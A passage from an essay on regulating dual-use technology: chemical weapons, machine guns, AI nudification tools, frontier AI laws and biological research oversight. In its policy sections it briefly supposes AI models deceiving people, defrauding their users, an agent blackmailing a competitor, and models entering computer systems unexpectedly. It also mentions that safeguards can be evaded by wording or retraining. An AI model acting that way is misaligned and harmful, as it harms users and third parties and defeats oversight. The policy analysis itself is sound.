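The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

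The condition about quantity makes the rule enforceable because inspectors cannot observe an intention, but they can weigh what is in a warehouse and compare it with what a pesticide factory would need.

Three lists, called schedules, determine how closely states and inspectors watch particular chemicals:

- **Schedule 1** contains nerve agents such as sarin and a few precursors that are one step away from them. They have almost no civilian use, and no country may hold more than one tonne in total.
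- **Schedule 2** contains chemicals with some commercial use, including an ingredient of ink that can also become mustard gas.
- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and now goes into plastics.

The ban also covers chemicals that are not on these lists. Chlorine is on none of them, but using it as a weapon still breaks the treaty. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents to the schedules only in 2019, after attackers used one in Salisbury in 2018, but the general purpose criterion had already banned them as weapons. A treaty with only a fixed list would have had the same weakness as the fixed definition in the British act of 1865.

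*Bond v. United States* (2014) showed the problem with such a broad definition. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the door handle, car and mailbox of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the American law that implements the Convention, since revenge is not a permitted purpose. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it did not believe Congress had meant to turn an ordinary local assault into a chemical weapons case. Read literally, a purpose test covers most of the chemicals under a kitchen sink, so prosecutors and courts must use some judgement.

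### Weapons banned for what they can do

American law treats machine guns more simply, by restricting the weapon regardless of what the owner intends to do with it. The definition covers a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". Congress taxed machine guns and required their registration in 1934. Since 1986 it has barred civilians, including collectors who would never hurt anyone, from having any machine gun that was not lawfully owned before May of that year.

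Even here the owner's state of mind matters a little. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), Harold Staples said that his rifle had never fired automatically while he owned it. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove an owner knew about the features that made the weapon a machine gun, but not that he planned to harm anyone.

A definition based on capability is easy to apply, but manufacturers can easily design around it. A bump stock lets a rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's finger, so it fires almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman with bump stocks killed dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal firearms agency classified them as machine guns. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected that classification six to three because the trigger still moves once for every shot.

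### From the image to the generator

Lawmakers first dealt with fake sexual images by regulating people's conduct. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, praised an American bill called the DEFIANCE Act for penalising people who make and distribute such images, whether they used an AI model or drew them in Microsoft Paint. Britain first made it a crime to share an intimate image of someone without consent, and then, as *Letter to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) describes, to create a fake one of an adult or ask someone else to. In 2026 Britain and the European Union also banned tools for making such images.

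| Law | Who can break it | Main test | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, generators of child sexual abuse images | Anyone who makes, has or supplies one | Someone made or adapted it for creating such images | 5 years in prison | Passed, but not in force by August 2026 |
| UK, nudification tools | Anyone who makes or supplies one | A reasonable person would think the maker or supplier meant it for this use | 3 years in prison | In force since 29 June 2026 |
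| EU, both kinds of tool | Providers and organisations that use them | For providers, intended purpose or missing safeguards; for users, purpose | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| US, Take It Down Act | Anyone who publishes an intimate image, real or fake | Knowing publication without consent | 2 years in prison, or 3 if the image shows a child | In force since May 2025 |

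The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains both British offences. Its rule on child sexual abuse images is close to the American rule on machine guns. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner meant to make an image. Owners have a defence if they prove that they did not know what the program was and had no reason to suspect it. The Act defines the tool as any "thing", including a program, electronic information or an online service, so the definition can cover model weights.

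The offence for nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude ones, does not cover possession. It also gives makers a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from creating an image without the subject's consent. The difference is probably because adults, unlike children, can consent to a fake nude image, so a tool that makes one may have a lawful use.

Both British offences are easiest to apply to software built for abuse. But the scandal that pushed lawmakers to act involved Grok, xAI's general-purpose chatbot, which people used to undress women in photographs. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces the European ban to that controversy and describes it as covering tools whose "primary purpose" is to make such images. By that description, the ban would not cover Grok, because undressing people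 was never its main purpose.

The final European text is broader. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the ban was not in the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added it the following spring. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban in either of two cases:

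1. It intends the system to make these images.
2. The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make them, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

In the second case, a provider can break the law even if it doesn't want any abusive images to be made. This goes well beyond *Grokster*, where the lack of a filter was only supporting evidence of intent.

The regulation's preamble also limits the ban. Providers may still develop the technical ability to generate and edit images. An organisation does not break the ban by using a poorly protected system for ordinary work or by producing a banned image by accident. Testers may try to make a system produce abuse material to check that it complies. The AI Act also does not cover individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so making fake nude images of a neighbour at home is a matter for national criminal law.

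American federal law still focuses on the image. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours, and Britain now has the same deadline. The Act does not punish someone who builds a nudification app, or who makes a fake nude image of an adult and keeps it private. Separate laws on child sexual abuse material do punish making or possessing many such images, but they too target the images, not the software.

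The Constitution may be part of the reason. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on "virtual" child pornography, made without real children, because it covered material that was neither obscene nor a record of abuse. An American ban on generators would probably face a similar challenge if it covered such material.

It is too early to compare results. The European ban has applied for only a few days, and the British offence against nudification tools for five months.

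### What decides the outcome

Four factors explain most of these rules.

The video recorder was protected because enough of its use was lawful, but the law does not judge a tool by that share alone. Few owners of registered machine guns ever used them in crimes, yet Congress still stopped civilians from acquiring new ones. The share of lawful use also depends on how broadly one defines the tool. Undressing strangers in images was a small part of what people did with Grok, but almost all use of that function was abusive.

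Severity matters more when nobody can undo the harm. A court can make an infringer pay for lost sales, but nobody can bring back people killed by a nerve agent or recall a fake nude image once strangers have copied it.

Lawmakers also regulate the tool when they cannot catch the people who misuse it. The Court observed in *Grokster* that when millions of people infringe, suing the distributor may be the only practical remedy. A person can make a fake nude image alone on a phone, and the victim may learn of it only after it has spread. By contrast, New York's cameras identify speeding cars, which lets the city plan speed limiters for repeat offenders only.

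The last factor is whether a maker can remove the harmful function and leave the rest. The European rule relies on makers being able to do this, because an image editor that blocks requests to undress people in photos is still useful for other edits. Sony could not have built a recorder that recognised which programmes a viewer was allowed to copy. Chemists cannot remove the danger from a toxic chemical either, which is why the Convention controls purposes and quantities.

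| Tool | Lawful use | Worst likely harm | Catching the user | Removing the harmful function | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Nearly all | A death | Usually possible | Impossible | Conduct rules, and possession with intent |
| Car | Nearly all | Several deaths | Usually possible, thanks to number plates | Partly possible, for example by capping speed | Conduct rules, licences and product standards |
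| Nerve-agent precursor | From almost none to most, depending on the chemical | Mass killing | Hard before an attack | Impossible | A purpose test, limits on quantity and inspections |
| General-purpose model | Nearly all, but very little for some functions | From a fake review to mass killing | Easier on the developer's servers than with open weights | Possible for some functions | Different rules for different functions |

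The hammer and the car fit the usual starting point well, although the car needs more rules because careless driving can kill. The chemical precursor shows that the severity of a possible harm can outweigh lawful use. Even when farms and factories use nearly all of a chemical, the small remainder could kill so many people that governments accept inspections of everyone who makes it in large quantities.

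A general-purpose model does not fit in one category, which complicates the dispute over whether to regulate AI models or only their uses. Its developer can block fake nude images of real people with little effect on other users. But Ng doubts that a model could tell a spammer who wants fake product reviews from a customer who wants help with an honest one, so punishing the spammer is the more sensible rule. A model that finds security flaws is like the network scanner under section 3A, because defenders and intruders want the same thing from it. The harm from a nerve agent is severe enough to justify blocking detailed help with one, even if some of the people who ask are honest chemists. The Convention's check on quantity would not help in any of these cases, since a single copy of a model can serve any number of purposes.

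Treating each function separately works only if the safeguards against harmful functions hold. Coglianese and Crum note that users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards with clever wording, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Under the European regulation, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, including whether it is open source, and safeguards do not have to withstand "significant technical modification". A provider could therefore lawfully publish a well-protected open-weight model, and someone else could then remove the protection. In Britain, adapting a model to make child sexual abuse images will be an offence once that section is in force, but the police will still have to find the offenders.

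## The argument for regulating uses of AI and not models, premise by premise

In 2024 Andrew Ng opposed S.B. 1047, the Californian bill on AI safety, by comparing AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers pay whenever somebody used a motor to build a bomb, they would stop making motors or make them too small to be useful. He wanted legislators to regulate bombs rather than motors.

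Others in the field agree, and IEEE Spectrum has published an essay titled *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, says that a model's creator, like the developer of a web browser or a calculator, cannot rule out harmful uses (quoted in Willison, 2024). Howard would regulate AI in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, where it could do the most harm.

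*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues for regulating how AI is used instead of how models are built. No single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is still liable. American lawmakers also did not regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email. Rules about use can continue to apply as technology changes. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, an American health privacy law that predates the wide use of algorithms in medicine and still governs how AI tools handle patients' data.

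Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, so it would gain from lighter rules on developers. This interest is a reason to ask for evidence when the firm says what regulation would cost, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The argument has five premises:

1. A model does harm only when somebody uses it.
2. The authorities can find that person and hold them to account.
3. Holding people to account after the harm is enough.
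4. Developers cannot foresee or control what people do with a model.
5. Rules on development cost more than they save.

The conclusion is that the law should regulate what people do with AI and not the models themselves. Ng and Howard rely mainly on the claim about foresight and control, and Perault relies mainly on the claim about cost.

### The appeal to history

Perault also says that governments have long regulated how people use technology, not how companies make it. Tom Wheeler agrees in a Brookings essay, where he compares regulating AI itself to regulating the wind instead of stormproofing houses.

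The record is more mixed. Legislators left hammers and internet protocols alone, but the steamboat law of 1852 set a strength test for boilers, and federal standards have governed car design since the 1960s. Congress protected railway workers in 1893 by requiring automatic couplers and power brakes on trains, and federal standards for the track itself followed in the 1970s. These railway laws count against Wheeler's own example, since he writes that governments regulated effects of the railways such as rates and worker safety and left tracks and switches alone.

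A boiler or a railway coupler can kill people even when everyone uses it as intended, while an email protocol cannot. History therefore supports both rules on a technology itself and rules on its uses, and the choice for general-purpose AI depends on which of these technologies it resembles.

### Harm comes from use

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe several dangers that can arise before a developer sells anything. A foreign government might steal a powerful but poorly guarded training method. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. The developer might use an unreleased model to make money on the financial markets. Some dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving people, may develop during training, and customers have little ability to detect them. A rule that binds users makes little sense if the system defrauds its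 own user.

Defenders of the premise can reply that a developer running its own model is also a user. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on use could cover the trading example, and one could add that a stolen method hurts nobody until the thief uses it. The premise is then true, but it no longer supports the conclusion, because if "use" includes what a developer does internally, a law about uses has to cover the developer's security and testing, which the argument was supposed to leave unregulated.

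Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* raises the different problem of harm that builds up across many products. If smartphones have damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app did it, and no regulator examining one release at a time would have noticed. This is a fair objection to regulating uses one by one, but it applies equally to regulating models one by one.

### The authorities can find and punish the user

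Perault points out that existing laws against fraud, discrimination and other harms contain no exception for AI. He thinks governments may lack the capacity to enforce them, so he suggests training prosecutors and helping agencies share information. These measures make sense for crimes that a person directs and profits from.

Regulating uses is less helpful with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Leicht expects some agents to serve many people at once, and others to have such vague instructions that the agents represent nobody in particular. If someone told an agent to win back lost customers and it blackmailed a competitor, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the person intended blackmail.

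Legislators could hold users liable for what their AI agents do, much as employers are liable for what their staff do. Leicht objects that strict liability, which applies even to people who were careful, improves behaviour only if those people can reduce the risk, and that nobody can predict an agent's actions in detail. This objection seems too strong, because a user who cannot predict an agent's actions can still supervise it, limit its access to money or choose a more reliable one. But only the developer can change how the agent behaves in general, and a law that held only users liable would not give the developer a direct reason to do so.

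### Punishment after the fact is enough

The threat of paying damages does not make people careful enough when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after the 1986 article in which Steven Shavell showed it.

A hypothetical company with $20 million in assets sells an AI service that could cause an accident costing other people $1 billion. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would make the accident ten times less likely.

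| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident each year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average yearly harm to others | $10 million | $1 million |
| Average yearly damages the company pays | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Yearly cost of the safeguard | None | $2 million |

The safeguard prevents an average of $9 million of harm a year for $2 million, so it is worth buying. But the company can never lose more than its $20 million, so the safeguard reduces its expected damages by only $180,000. The company does better by taking the risk, even if the courts are certain to find it liable, and larger awards would not change that. In this example, only a company with more than about $222 million to lose would buy the safeguard.

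Regulating only uses makes the problem worse, because the person who misuses a model usually has much less money than the company that built it. Adam Mudd, the teenager who rented out an attack program, could hardly have compensated everyone his customers attacked, and many steamboat owners could not have paid their victims under the 1838 law.

Supporters of the premise have two replies, compulsory insurance and prison. If the law required the invented company to carry insurance for the full $1 billion, buying the safeguard would cut a fair premium from $10 million to $1 million, so the company would buy it. But someone would have to check for the insurer that the safeguard worked, and the insurer's conditions would then amount to a privately run product standard. Prison can deter people who have no money, but it works better against deliberate crimes than against carelessness, because careless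 people don't expect an accident.

The premise is therefore reasonable for fake reviews and most fraud, where losses are limited and courts can order repayment, but it fails for rare disasters whose damages exceed what anyone could pay. New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, focuses on such disasters. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The definition includes cases in which a model, without meaningful human supervision, does something that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it.

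### Developers cannot foresee or control uses

Howard is right that nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. An essay in Fortune (2026) makes the same point to argue against certifying systems before release, noting that nobody can predict what a system might do with a tool that does not exist yet. It recommends evaluating systems continuously in real use.

Legislators who write rules for particular uses face the same difficulty, and they usually know less about AI than developers do. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Jeremie Harris told Canadian members of parliament that people might use one model in health care today and in space exploration tomorrow. He called regulating such a model use by use a losing game of whack-a-mole, at least for the most extreme risks.

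A general law against fraud avoids this problem because it defines the harm and not the method, so it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. This supports Perault's argument, which mostly calls for governments to enforce such laws. It supports Howard's argument less, because his approach requires somebody to decide in advance which areas count as high-risk.

Developers also have some control over misuse. They cannot stop all of it, but they can make a model refuse some requests, and under the European ban on tools that undress people in photographs, they are already expected to have reasonable safeguards. Developers also know best what their models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that even with strong regulation, the public will depend on them for that information for the foreseeable future. Developers' lack of foresight is a good reason not to make them pay for every harm, but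 it does not justify excusing them from looking for dangers and reporting what they find.

### Rules on development cost more than they save

Perault worries most about start-ups. He argues that rules on models would reduce competition because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a start-up cannot. He does not estimate the cost of compliance.

Lawmakers have mostly answered this concern with thresholds. New York's full requirements apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. If so, the law adds little to their costs and may add little to safety, except that a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own published rules.

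Rules on use can be more expensive than rules on models because they cover many more people. Until March 2025 the Texas legislature was considering H.B. 1709, which would have applied to most companies that used AI in decisions affecting people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. Each company would have had to write a risk management plan and an assessment of the system's effects. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill could have covered an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. That reading may be extreme, and they don't estimate the cost. The bill shows that rules on use can be burdensome, but it doesn't refute Perault's argument, because he prefers existing law to special rules like these.

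Leicht also objects more broadly to treating AI as a product. The same knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor for children could also help a criminal. He argues that product rules address one kind of harm at a time, and that courts do not excuse a company for an injury just because its system has helped many other people. If each regulator considers only its own area, restrictions may accumulate without anyone weighing them against the benefits they prevent.

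He overstates the legal point, because courts in negligence cases often weigh the benefits of a product's design against its risks. American car standards also come with estimates of costs and benefits, but those estimates concern seat belts and steering columns, which have one main purpose. A regulator who wanted to remove a model's knowledge of chemistry would have to guess the value of everything else people do with that knowledge. This is a strong reason to avoid broad limits on what models can do. It is a much weaker reason to oppose requiring developers to test for specific dangers, because testing takes nothing away from users.

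### What legislators chose

The leading proposals for regulating models in 2023 were stricter than any American law that followed. Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that the abilities then spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and suggested that governments might license developers. OpenAI also called for licences that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

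| Rule | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 1047 | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Safety plan, reasonable care, means of shutdown, yearly outside audit | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's S.B. 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework and model reports; incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
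| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same developers | Similar documents; incident reports within 72 hours; registration | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, lower tier | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" | All of the above, plus risk assessment, safeguards, security and incident reports | Applies since August 2025 |
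| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls, outside audits and board review | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

S.B. 1047 came closest to the 2023 proposals. Developers would have had to plan for "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the state could have sued them for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Fines could have reached 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

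Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it too broad and not properly based on risk, according to CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), a summary from a technology industry association. In his veto message, he objected that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting, which is close to the argument for regulating uses. He also warned that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

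His second objection soon looked stronger. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released the first versions of o1, a model that uses extra computing power to reason before it answers. The smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. They found no research showing that models become especially dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. The figure was a rough way to cover the next generation of models. A model's total is also hard to define, because it is unclear whether to include failed training runs or the computing power that another model used to produce training data.

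A threshold based directly on danger would avoid these puzzles, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their models, because the law would apply to them only after they found one.

Newsom signed S.B. 53 on 29 September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Both laws kept the 10²⁶ threshold, so neither state accepted that the law should regulate only uses of AI. But they dropped the most demanding parts of S.B. 1047, and neither requires a means of shutdown or an outside audit. S.B. 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. The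 final version instead forbids large developers from operating in the state without filing a disclosure statement.

New York is preparing to enforce the law. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to police the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the law relies more on publicity than on the threat of fines.

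Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027 and does require outside evaluation. CSIS concludes that the most burdensome state bills failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law. AEI, which has used the red flag law as a warning against precaution, has now also published a report that calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

The European Union's AI Act sorts particular uses of AI into four classes of risk and general-purpose models into two tiers. A model enters the upper tier if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, unless its provider shows that it does not belong there. The European Commission can also add smaller models. CSIS notes that the Act also covers wider harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine providers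 of general-purpose models since August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Having separate rules for AI models and AI systems creates problems when one set relies on the other's definitions. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents but defines a serious incident only for AI systems. Under the Act, a model is just one component of a system.

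The American federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

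The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies also aim to have a committee of independent directors review compliance by that date. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls are partly meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company that misses a date breaks no law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding.

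The state laws may also face a federal challenge. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to contest state AI laws in court. KPMG, a consultancy, wrote in August 2026 that it was not yet clear whether the task force would target the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### Regulating the company

The accord applies to companies, whatever models they build and whoever uses them. Ball and Ramakrishnan want binding law to work similarly, applying to any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research in a year, such as $1 billion. The law would cover the developer's security, staff vetting, testing and internal use of AI as well as its products.

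They compare banks with drug makers. Regulators approve medicines one by one because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. A bank's products change quickly, and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI service is more like the bank's products, because its developer keeps updating it and attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards. The history of the car also gives some support for regulating the company. Volkswagen's diesels passed their official tests, and General Motors withheld what it knew about a faulty switch, so the danger in both cases came partly from how the company behaved.

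Company-based regulation also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers often change existing models or combine several, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to define how large a change makes a model new. A regulated company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found.

New York's law already combines the two approaches. Its first version covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train advanced models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The final version keeps the threshold for models but uses a company's revenue to decide whether it has the full set of duties. Every three months, large developers must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.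 The law lets them decide when a modified model needs a new report, but they must explain how they decide. This avoids a rigid definition but lets a company choose criteria that suit it.

A company would find it hard to stay below the limit by splitting itself up, because New York counts the revenue of affiliated companies together and so few firms build the most advanced models that an attempt would be easy to notice. Basing the limit on revenue leaves a larger gap, since a start-up could raise billions of dollars and train a very powerful model before it had many customers. It would still have to publish basic information and report serious incidents, but the Act's fines for breaking those duties apply only to large developers. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a company fully.

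A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may not stay with a few rich companies. If much smaller developers could build models that help people make biological weapons, a law covering only the largest firms would not apply to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they do not have a very good answer. Strict limits on owning and using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of the most advanced models, and would still regulate the companies that build those models.

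## Dual-use research: classifying and overseeing dangerous experiments

Laws on AI models are meant to catch dangerous abilities before anybody uses them. Biologists have tried to identify dangerous experiments in advance since 1974, and several researchers now want to apply their methods to AI. The United States has tried a voluntary moratorium, a list of worrying experiments, a funding pause, reviews of grant proposals and finally a ban on funding.

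### Two meanings of dual-use

Before 2001, officials mostly called a technology dual-use if it had both civilian and military uses, and they controlled it through export licences. The term gained another meaning after Australian researchers accidentally created a mousepox virus with a 100 percent death rate. In this newer sense, research is dual-use if people could use its results for good or harm.

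*Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the two meanings only partly overlap. A highly lethal virus makes a poor military weapon because nobody can control it after its release, but that might not deter an apocalyptic cult. A drug that an army develops to treat traumatised soldiers has a military purpose but does good.

Much of biology could help somebody do harm, so American policy singled out a smaller class called "dual-use research of concern". *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) quotes the official definition, which covers life sciences research that people could directly misapply to pose "a significant threat with broad potential consequences" to public health and safety. The word "directly" excludes basic findings that would need years of further work before they helped an attacker.

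### Asilomar

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to stop two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type gave bacteria a resistance they did not already have, and the other put genes from animal viruses into DNA that bacteria can copy. The request was not legally binding. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause.

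They agreed that most of the work should go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four levels of containment:

| Level | When it applies | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazards and expect them to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
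| Low | The work creates new organisms that are probably no more harmful than existing ones | Staff-only access, and safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
| Moderate | The result might cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the room, weakened organisms |
| High | The result could cause severe harm | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened organisms |

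The weakened organisms were the most original part of the scheme. Biologists would breed bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so an escape would be much less dangerous. The participants also postponed a few experiments that they thought no existing laboratory could contain safely.

Berg and colleagues called their classification provisional and expected some of the hazards to prove smaller than people feared. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the scheme into guidelines for its grant holders in 1976. It began to relax them within three years, whereas Parliament took thirty-one years to exempt light cars from the Locomotive Act of 1865.

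The organisers moved quickly at the expense of a broader agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), says they excluded human genetic modification and possible abuses of the research, and so discussed "the means, not the ends". *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* notes that Matthew Meselson, a leading molecular biologist and expert on biological warfare, was not there.

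Asilomar's containment levels were designed for researchers who wanted to avoid accidents, and they offered no protection against someone who meant to cause harm. The organisers could have answered that governments were already dealing with weapons. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme.

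The meeting would also be hard to repeat. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, said in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that very few people could do this kind of work in 1975, but the tools are now cheap and widespread. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that if they didn't write the rules, less sympathetic outsiders would. The group was small and shared a fear of regulation, so it had good reason to agree quickly.

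### From a list of experiments to the bird flu papers

Concern about deliberate misuse grew after somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001. In 2004, a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that experts should review before anyone carried them out or published them. They included work that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a disease easier to spread or help a germ escape detection. The list described what an experiment might achieve and did not name particular organisms. The government also set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could give advice but not forbid anything.

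The board faced its hardest case in 2011, after two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. The US government had helped fund both groups. They said the work would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, while critics feared an accident or someone copying the experiments.

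In December 2011 the board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. In January flu researchers announced a sixty-day pause, which lasted a year. Meanwhile officials looked for a way to give the full papers only to people who needed them, and did not find one. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), Philip Campbell, then editor of *Nature*, later explained at a meeting that somebody would have to hold the data and decide who could see it, and that a university that received it could hardly keep it confidential.

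In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed itself, supporting publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. The members had heard more about the benefits for monitoring wild viruses and thought the revised papers gave less immediate help to an attacker. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

The new evidence may have justified the reversal, but the board also had few good options left. The viruses existed, Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and partial publication had turned out to be impractical. A review that starts when a manuscript reaches a journal can no longer prevent the experiment.

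The older meaning of dual-use also came into the dispute, because the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his manuscript abroad. American export controls would have been a weak tool here because they generally exempt published information, so a researcher can often escape them by publishing, however sensitive the content.

### Review before funding

The American government then moved the review to the start of a project, when an agency can still refuse the money.

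| Policy | What it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Seven types of experiment with any of 15 listed germs and toxins | The institution and the funding agency agree on a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2017 framework | Proposals likely to create a more dangerous germ with pandemic potential | The health department reviews the proposal before funding it |
| 2024 | Research of concern, and a higher category for work that could make any germ a pandemic threat | Review by the institution and the funder, strictest for the higher category |
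| 2026 | Work with any biological agent that risks one of seven outcomes and serious harm to society | No federal money; an independent body reviews borderline projects |

The 2017 framework ended a pause in new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The White House had imposed the pause in October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue.

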